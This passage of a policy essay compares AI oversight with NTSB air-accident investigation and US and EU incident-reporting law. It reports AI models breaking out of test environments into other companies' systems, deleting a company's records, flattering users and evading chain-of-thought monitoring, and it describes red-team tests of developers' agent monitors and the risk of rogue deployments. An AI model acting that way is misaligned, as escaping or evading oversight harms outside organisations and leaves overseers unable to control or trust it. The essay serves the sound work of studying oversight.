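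The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow within months.

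A reviewer examining one finished model could hardly have reached these conclusions, because they depend on how a company runs and monitors many agents at once. They also rest on access that the companies could have refused. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* records that METR wrote a private report for each participant and that the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly. This approval right is less damaging than a veto over conclusions, but a company could still remove the fact that makes a conclusion persuasive. In its progress report, METR says that the monitors varied in quality but does not name the weak ones, so a customer cannot use that finding to choose between companies.

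One part of the assessment took place inside Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in March that its researcher David Rein had spent three weeks testing some of the company's systems for monitoring agents, with substantial access and staff available to answer questions. Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. In METR's view, none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. This result is useful to both Anthropic and outsiders, because a company's report on itself is more credible once someone has tried to break the systems it describes.

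### The test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR repeated the exercise at OpenAI, this time with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Kaufman and METR's Rein had access to OpenAI's internal code, the instructions and settings of its monitors, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's research and security staff, and METR published an account in October.

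METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring and found several ways an agent could in principle escape it, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, announced tighter security for research and wider monitoring of chains of thought. By late October, the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it also monitored all internal use in which a frontier model had tools.

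The visit did not cause all of these changes. Some were already in progress when it began, and OpenAI had a more urgent reason to act, because in July its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not verified this. A supervisor with a right to return could run the same tests again. Without one, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the repairs, much as US bank examiners must now often rely on a bank's internal auditors.

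Both developers let outsiders try to defeat their defences and publish that they had succeeded. OpenAI has gone further in principle, calling in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* for stronger public institutions to conduct pre-deployment evaluations and support independent assessments.

### How long a fault can last between visits

Suppose inspectors visit every *T* days and always find a fault if there is one. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day between visits, it goes undetected for *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at most. With annual visits, that is six months on average and up to a year.

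A developer that released four models every seven weeks would release about 15 in six months. Inspectors would have to visit every two weeks to bring the average wait for an inspection down to one week.

Inspectors also miss some faults. If each visit has a chance *q* of finding a fault, it takes 1/*q* visits on average to find it. The first visit comes an average of *T*/2 after the fault appears, and each further visit adds *T*, so the average wait is *T*(1/*q* − 1/2). If visits are annual and each has a 50% chance of finding the fault, the average wait is a year and a half.

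The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because many faults in AI systems probably begin when a developer releases a model, gives it a new tool or changes a safeguard, rather than on random days. Inspectors who visited soon after such changes could find more faults with the same number of visits, provided the developer had to announce the changes.

Outside inspectors on any realistic timetable would not have caught the September training agent, which OpenAI stopped within hours. The developer's own monitors have to detect failures that fast, and an outside inspector can check whether those monitors work.

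### Ten thousand alerts for nine real cases

Checking a monitor is hard because harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions in a month, and 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but only about one in 1,100 of its alerts is real.

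The volume is realistic. AiNews reported in early 2026 that OpenAI was using a system built on its GPT-5.4 model to monitor its agents across tens of millions of sessions. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the invented company's alerts would need about 1,700 hours, or more than 40 working weeks, to review one month's alerts. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms in a row may also stop looking closely.

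A company can set the monitor to flag less, but the monitor will then miss more real cases. Or the company can add a second monitor that examines only the alerts. If the second monitor dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, people will have about 108 alerts to read, 8 of them real. OpenAI has a similar system on a larger scale, which starts with probes that read signals inside the model. Suspicious sessions then go to a model that reviews them, next to an investigating agent, and then to a further automated investigation before people respond.

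The calculation for two monitors assumes that they make different mistakes. If both miss the same trick, the second adds no protection against it.

An inspector would most like to find the harmful sessions that raised no alert, but reading sessions at random is unlikely to catch them. If ten sessions in ten million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Developers therefore also test their monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where they know what the monitor should flag. An outside inspector could supply such cases without telling the monitoring team, which would also show how quickly people respond. These tests would still cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to simulate.

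People notice some problems that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers production incidents in general, so it provides little direct evidence about agents that deceive their developers, but it is a good reason to give users and staff a way to reach the supervisor. The paper adds that a developer may be unable to detect some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, and will learn of them only if someone affected complains.

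### Private logs, trade secrets and AI monitors

The most informative logs are often the most private. People tell chatbots about illnesses and debts, and companies give them unpublished code. Removing names offers limited protection, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data. A supervisor could begin by monitoring a developer's internal use of its systems, which involves employees rather than the public. Inspectors could read selected customer conversations on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. Copying every conversation to a government computer would itself seriously threaten privacy and create a tempting target for thieves.

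Trade secrets are a different problem, because the company itself wants to keep them. Reed and colleagues observe that knowledge of an AI system's risks tends to stay with whichever company in the supply chain has it, probably because of commercial confidentiality, so the business that finally uses the system may never learn of them. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a competitor could copy a training method and an attacker could use a description of a monitor's weaknesses. METR had to accept its approval arrangement to see such material at all. Bank supervisors have a better arrangement, because the law gives them access to confidential records and requires them to keep much of what they see confidential, so they don't need a bank's permission to draw conclusions from it. An AI supervisor with the same powers could withhold technical details and still publicly name a company that had failed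 to fix a problem.

Nobody can read 10 million sessions, so developers use AI to monitor AI. This may work well when the monitoring model is cheaper and more predictable than the model it monitors, but it works less well if both come from the same developer and similar training has produced the same undesirable behaviors in each. An outside overseer could reduce that risk by running some checks with another company's model.

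The monitors also depend heavily on the chain of thought. In its assessment of early 2026, METR thought that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. By September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what the model was doing.

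If later models are harder to monitor, an inspector will learn less each year from the same kinds of logs. That would make it risky to rely on an old assessment, even if nobody has changed the monitors since. Records of what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent, will still be useful, but they often leave its purpose unclear. An agent that copies a database may be making a backup or preparing to take the data out of the company.

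### Who can halt a system

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about its weaknesses but did not make it fix them in time. A supervisor of AI developers would need the power to make a developer stop, and the developer would need a way to stop quickly.

Researchers at OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. That is a large improvement on two and a half hours. The stop acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. Frontier models used in research also stop if the central control system goes down, according to 日本時事新聞. But OpenAI's staff give the order to stop, and METR and Redwood had no power to give one during their visit.

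The US government can already force a suspension in some circumstances, as it did in June when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written specifically to allow such suspensions. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

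A House bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Possible triggers for an order include a model that hides its abilities or evades orders to shut down, a loss of control, and conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Developers would also have to build the means to stop their models, report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

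The range of responses is a strength of the bill. Hospitals and businesses now rely on these models, so an official who could only shut one down completely might wait too long to act. Slowing or partly suspending a model is easier to justify while the evidence is incomplete.

The triggers are less satisfactory. Deaths and damage are easy to recognise, but by then the harm has already happened. Discovering hidden abilities would give an earlier warning, but the secretary would struggle to learn of them from incident reports alone, because the developer may not have noticed them either. The power to halt would be much more useful to a government that also had inspectors inside the company.

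The maximum fine of $20 million a day would also affect smaller companies much more than larger ones. One day's fine would be 4% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, but only 0.1% for one that makes $20 billion. Managers at the larger company might decide to pay for a few days while they argued with the government.

Other countries also worry that the United States could cut off their access to American AI models. Politico reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, after the White House abruptly restricted new models. A foreign hospital that depends on such a model could lose access to it because of a US government decision it had no chance to contest.

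An order to halt a model cannot stop copies that have been stolen or downloaded. For models on the developer's own machines, a supervisor could at least check in advance that the shutdown switch works by ordering an unannounced drill and timing the shutdown.

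## How air accidents are investigated

Shutting down a system limits the damage from a failure but does not explain why it happened. In US aviation, the NTSB investigates why accidents happen, and Shneiderman uses it as his model for investigating software failures. The NTSB's inquiry into a collision near Washington in January 2025 produced an unusually full public record. Much of the inquiry concerned another government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control.

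On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying down the Potomac River hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The helicopter crew had told the controller twice that they could see the jet, but the recordings suggest they did not know they were about to hit it.

### From the first call to the probable cause

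An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recorders until investigators take them over. NTSB managers then decide whether to send anyone. The agency takes on more than 1,300 domestic accidents and incidents a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), but its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records only 242 domestic investigations that it sent investigators to that year.

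For a major accident, the NTSB sends a "Go Team" under an investigator-in-charge. Each specialist leads a working group on one subject, such as engines, weather, air traffic control or the crew's fatigue and training. A board member accompanies the team as spokesperson. The team sets up a command post, usually in a hotel, and meets every evening to review progress, according to the NTSB's (2024) guidance for organisations involved in an accident.

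The recorders go to the NTSB's headquarters. One stores flight data such as speed and altitude, and the other stores cockpit sound. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave the Senate an example of their value in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but at that moment somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the key words. Without the helicopter's recording, investigators might well have concluded that the crew ignored an instruction.

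The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and other organisations involved lend technical staff to its working groups under what it calls the party system. *The Party System*, an NTSB guide, explains that the agency chooses all the parties except the FAA, which has a legal right to take part. Lawyers may not participate, and everyone sent by a party answers to the NTSB. Company staff must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold relevant information. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules.

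Each working group keeps field notes. Every member signs them and can add objections. A manufacturer that has signed the notes will find it harder to dispute the basic facts a year later. The parties then check the factual reports for errors. They take no part in the analysis, but they can submit their own findings, which become public.

A company that helps investigate its own product has a conflict of interest. The NTSB accepts this because the company usually knows the product better than anyone else and can start on repairs as soon as it sees the evidence.

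The NTSB sometimes also holds a public hearing, where witnesses answer questions but board members do not debate the cause. The hearing on the Washington collision lasted 33 hours over three days, and the public file on the accident grew to more than 19,000 pages.

The staff then reconstruct the sequence of events and test the possible explanations. Many of their findings rule out a possible cause. In this case both crews were qualified, and no mechanical failure in either aircraft contributed to the accident. The control tower had fewer staff than its target but enough that night to give the helicopters a separate controller, though the supervisor had left one controller doing both jobs.

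In late January 2026, the board voted in public on 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The FAA received 33 of the recommendations and the Army eight, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The board also voted on a "probable cause", quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*. It consists mainly of decisions by the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had not acted on advice to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

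People made mistakes that night, but another crew could have made the same ones later. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the helicopter route's 200-foot limit. Even a helicopter that kept to that limit, over the east bank of the river, would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to that runway.

### Prevention without blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) carries out US duties under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator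 is based, may each send a representative, so American investigators take part when a Boeing crashes in Indonesia.

The U.S. Code supports this purpose by barring the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. It also limits the release of cockpit recordings and their use in court. Victims can still sue, and their lawyers can use the facts that investigators collected, but the lawyers cannot read the board's finding of probable cause to a jury. The board can therefore criticise a company without deciding who pays damages, and witnesses have somewhat less reason to keep quiet.

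NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, copy relevant records and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. They do not investigate crimes, so if an accident turns out to be a criminal act, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB's outline of its work.

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1974. The NTSB has no regulatory power, which limits its influence but also protects its judgement, because a board that wrote safety rules would eventually have to investigate them. The Federal Reserve had the same problem when it reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

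The arrangement worked less well when the FAA itself was under scrutiny. The NTSB can drop a manufacturer from an investigation, but the FAA takes part by right, and its representatives do not have to sign the certification. Homendy told the Senate that the FAA had repeatedly failed to supply information, sometimes after agreeing to do so. Some FAA staff feared retaliation and spoke to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. At its own hearing, the NTSB had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because it was concerned that the managers' presence was influencing the subordinates' answers.

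### Near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a national reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

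Airlines and air traffic controllers now have similar programmes, and radar adds evidence that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Homendy's testimony contains these counts for the area around Reagan National:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 85 |
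| Radar tracks | January 2018 to February 2025 | Encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | 348 |
| The FAA's automated risk system | October 2021 to December 2024 | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude | About 390 a month |
| Airliners' collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | Urgent instructions to climb or descend | About 15 a month |
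| Army hazard reports | The year before the collision | Reports of any kind from the brigade's pilots | 0 |

Few of these encounters were likely to end in a collision, and some were probably routine. But nobody put the evidence together. The FAA looked at some of the radar data in this way only after the accident. Its automated system had produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as near collisions. They were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and two aircraft can come dangerously close without anyone breaking one.

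Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off a warning in an airliner, because their own aircraft lacked the warning equipment and the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures once it learned of the warnings.

Some of the airport's controllers understood the danger. After a near miss in 2013 close to the site of the later collision, they proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route. They also wanted to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA rejected the hotspots, saying that the term applied to movement on the ground.

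The tower also had an automatic conflict alarm, which could be heard in 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. Homendy cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alarms are nuisance alarms. Controllers who hear them all day may become slower to react, much like a reviewer who works through thousands of false alerts about AI agents.

### Advice that the FAA could refuse

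The NTSB can recommend changes before it publishes its final report. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway concerned. Three days later, the FAA went further than the board had asked and removed that part of the route from its charts. The FAA acted even though the board had no legal power to compel it, probably because the danger was obvious and the remedy was easy to carry out.

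The board has had much less success with a collision-warning technology called ADS-B In. Most aircraft near large US airports already have to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. ADS-B In lets a crew receive other aircraft's broadcasts. The jet had an older system, which announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before the collision without saying where the traffic was. That system does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground.

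In an NTSB simulation, ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, each time with the helicopter's direction and distance. Homendy told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried ADS-B In, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* (2026). In its written finding, the board concluded more cautiously that the crew could have acted earlier. According to Flying, the helicopter would also have needed a working ADS-B Out, but it was not transmitting.

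The board had recommended ADS-B In several times over two decades. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, it asked the FAA to require the equipment for air tour operators in busy areas. The FAA replied in November 2024 that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time". The Washington collision happened about two months later. A rule for tour operators would not have covered the airliner, but the refusal shows that the FAA could turn down the board's advice for years without having to justify itself to anyone with the power to overrule it.

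In September 2026, the NTSB classed the FAA's responses to 11 of the board's 33 recommendations as unacceptable, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The board uses that label when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. The FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in several cities but had not said whether it would require ADS-B In. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had told Reuters in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

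The main objection is cost. According to the Eno Center, fitting ADS-B In to an existing airliner costs around $50,000. Some members of the House also worried about the burden on private pilots, and Homendy answered that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400.

The board could only try to persuade Congress. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the equipment, but the bill fell one vote short in the House under a procedure that needed a two-thirds majority. In February the NTSB (2026) objected to a rival House bill, the ALERT Act, which would not have required the equipment. A month later it said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that a revised version would address its recommendations, and the House passed that version in April by 396 votes to 10.

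Negotiators from the two chambers settled the ADS-B In provisions in November (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026) and announced a final text on 7 December (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The announcement came more than 22 months after the collision, and the text was still not law.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All three forms of oversight failed or came too late in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail in a single activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

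Pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. Boeing had also assumed that a crew would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so the test was much easier than the real emergency.

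On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but their written report left out much of what happened. Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA now had to decide whether the other aircraft were safe to fly. On 7 November it ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to their manuals. Later that month, Indonesian investigators published flight data that showed the repeated nose-down commands. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a permanent fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

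Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after the same software again responded to a false sensor reading. China grounded the aircraft type the next day, and the FAA did so two days later. The FAA had the main facts and an estimate of the danger within weeks of the first crash, so the investigators had not been too slow, but the agency judged that a warning to pilots would be enough for the time being.

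The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors and cannot push the nose down repeatedly. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

Better design review could not prevent every failure, though. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, a defect that only inspection during or after production could have caught.

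### Why the method works, and where it fails

Flying on a large airline is far safer than it was in the 1960s, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to investigations, because engines, simulators and navigation equipment also improved over the same period. Researchers could measure the effect of workplace inspections by comparing workplaces that were inspected at random with ones that were not. They cannot do the same for air crashes, because no country chooses at random which ones to investigate. The NTSB acknowledges in its annual report that its full impact is difficult to quantify. The best evidence comes from specific changes that followed directly from an investigation, such as the closure of the helicopter route.

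The method is likely to suit aviation for several reasons. Recorders usually survive a crash. Nobody can hide the loss of an airliner, and such losses are rare enough for a small agency to study each one closely. Thousands of similar aircraft stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident can protect passengers for a long time. Airlines and manufacturers also share an interest in finding the cause, since a crash can frighten people away from flying altogether.

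Speed is probably the weakest point. According to Wood (2026), in *NTSB Final Report*, the NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, while ICAO's guidance calls for a final report within 12 months where possible. The board took a year to reach its findings on the Washington collision and about 17 months on the Alaska Airlines accident. Urgent recommendations make up for some of this delay, but only if investigators understand the danger early.

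Limited staffing makes delays more likely. The NTSB had 445 employees at its peak in the 2024 fiscal year and 416 in September 2025, and it expected more to leave. Each major accident also takes specialists away from other cases. An older NTSB *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that one large investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists, many of them from the parties to the investigation.

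That dependence on the parties is awkward when one of them breaks the rules. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation because the company had shared details with reporters and speculated about the cause. Boeing remained a party, presumably because investigators still needed its records and engineers.

Recorders can lose evidence that investigators need. The Alaska Airlines cockpit recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound, and it recorded over the audio of the accident because nobody switched it off in time.

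### What AI shares with aviation

AI developers can keep better records than airlines can. A log can hold every prompt, every action and the model's chain of thought, and investigators can run the same model again under nearly the same conditions, which they can't do with a flight crew. But the developer normally decides what to keep and who may see it, and even a complete log may not show why a model acted as it did.

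AI failures are also less visible than crashes. A developer can keep an internal incident private, and some harms don't appear as a single event. Duties to report incidents are recent and incomplete, so an investigator might not know what to investigate.

Every copy of a model is the same, so a flaw found in one exists in all, and a developer that hosts the model can fix every copy at once. However, a report that took a year would often concern a model that people no longer used. Investigators of AI would do better to focus on what outlasts a model, such as how a developer isolates its tests and who can stop a test.

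AI developers only partly share the airlines' interest in safety. Several have let outsiders test their monitoring and publish the weaknesses, which suggests that they want to find faults. But airline passengers can switch to another airline if they think theirs is unsafe, while an AI agent can damage the computers of people who were never the developer's customers.

The United States also has no equivalent of the NTSB for most AI. The board can investigate software in a car or an aircraft, as it did after Herzberg's death, but no safety board can subpoena a developer's records after a coding agent breaks into another company. A national board for AI has only been proposed.

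Such a board could not easily copy the NTSB's division between accidents and crimes. Air accident investigators can usually hand a case to the police once they suspect sabotage. But a single AI incident may involve a careless developer, a criminal user and an agent that concealed its actions, so safety investigators would have to work alongside prosecutors from the start. That might make engineers much less willing to talk.

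## Reporting AI incidents and finding their causes

Airlines must report accidents immediately, but an AI developer may not have to report a failure to anyone, depending on where it does business and how the law there defines an incident.

### What developers must report

These are the main duties under European and American law, based largely on the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues:

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline after discovery | Status in December 2026 |
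|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Little to apply to yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
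| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not general-purpose models as such. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. For now, frontier developers report under Article 55. Those that signed the Code of Practice have also accepted deadlines close to Article 73's and a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

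SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Three of its four kinds require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

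In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic published the cases, though SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act required one. One model deleted a company's records, but an authority would have to decide whether that was serious harm to property, and whether the Act covers a model under test.

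The deadlines start on the day the developer learns of an incident. If a break-in happens in January and the developer discovers it in August, a report in August is still on time. The rules therefore do little about slow detection, and a developer that rarely searches its logs will have fewer incidents to report.

### Whether a near miss counts

Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's appointment database, and a technician restores it from a backup an hour later. The EU's definition probably doesn't cover this, because the disruption was reversible and no patient was harmed. SB 53 doesn't cover it either. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, would accept it, because it includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm.

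Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries have such systems. Reporting everything would burden developers and the officials who read the reports. But some harms are serious only in aggregate, so officials who see only the worst individual cases would miss them.

Incidents are also difficult to count. Anthropic counts four break-ins, but one of them consists of four test runs that attacked the same company, so counting each run separately would give seven. Until developers agree on a method, a rise in reported incidents could reflect only a change in how some developers count.

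Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of an incident that does not depend on a threshold of harm. Before release, a developer would write a safety case for national security. Any event that weakened a claim in it would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. If the case claimed that a model could not help an amateur find flaws in software, one amateur's success with the model's help would be reportable even if the amateur never attacked anyone.

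This is probably the best definition for learning from near misses, but the developer writes the claims in the safety case, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. Someone outside the company would have to check them first. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly deployed models, so it would have missed failures in tests before release.

### Two bills in Congress

Federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed one in June 2026. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026) would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain events, including theft of a model's weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. Developers would also have to report some dangerous abilities, such as skill at attacking important software, even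 if no one had used them.

The bill covers near misses only if something other than the developer's safeguards, such as luck or a third party, prevented the harm. That leaves out useful warnings from safeguards that worked, such as the collision alarms on airliners near Reagan National, which went off often enough to be a sign of danger.

Another exclusion covers behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in hacking tests, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A developer in that position could argue that it had nothing to report. But the exclusion might not apply, because the tests were designed to elicit attacks on a simulated network, not on real companies.

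Moran would protect developers that report incidents. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. This goes further than the aviation rule, which keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits. The protection has exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for responding to a risk to public safety, and the second is broad enough to cause disputes. The reports would also be exempt from public disclosure. These protections might make engineers more candid, but customers would learn nothing from the reports.

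The Commerce Department could issue subpoenas and fine a developer up to $2 million a day. The subpoenas are for checking compliance with the Act, so the department could use them to prove that a report was missing. It is less clear whether the department could use them to find out why a model failed.

Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, takes nearly the opposite approach. Besides setting rules on review before release, it would let companies, researchers and civil society groups report incidents voluntarily to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An incident would be any event that "materially increases" the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment, which would include many near misses. NIST would publish suitable cases in a database, naming those affected only if they agreed. It would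 also identify causes in the system, its deployment and the way people operated it, but would have to rely on whatever information people chose to send.

Neither bill has become law, and both have the same January deadline as the AI Kill Switch Act. Their approaches could work together, as compulsory accident notices and voluntary reports to NASA do in aviation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends combining compulsory disclosure of severe incidents with a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST modelled on NASA's.

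### The evidence an investigator needs

An incident report usually establishes that something happened, but an investigator needs much more information to find out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what information developers should keep.

The activity log should record, with timestamps, everything that went into the agent and everything that came out, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web pages and files the agent read, its chain of thought and its actions. It should also cover the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and carries out its outputs. An agent may fail to fix a program because the scaffolding never passed it the error messages, and a log of the model alone would not make that obvious.

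System documentation covers how the developer trained the model and what changed between versions. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. An investigator would have struggled to form that hypothesis without a list of the changes.

Tool records should cover what the agent could do, whose passwords it used, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. If an agent buys the wrong thing, for instance, the investigator will want to know what was already in the shopping basket.

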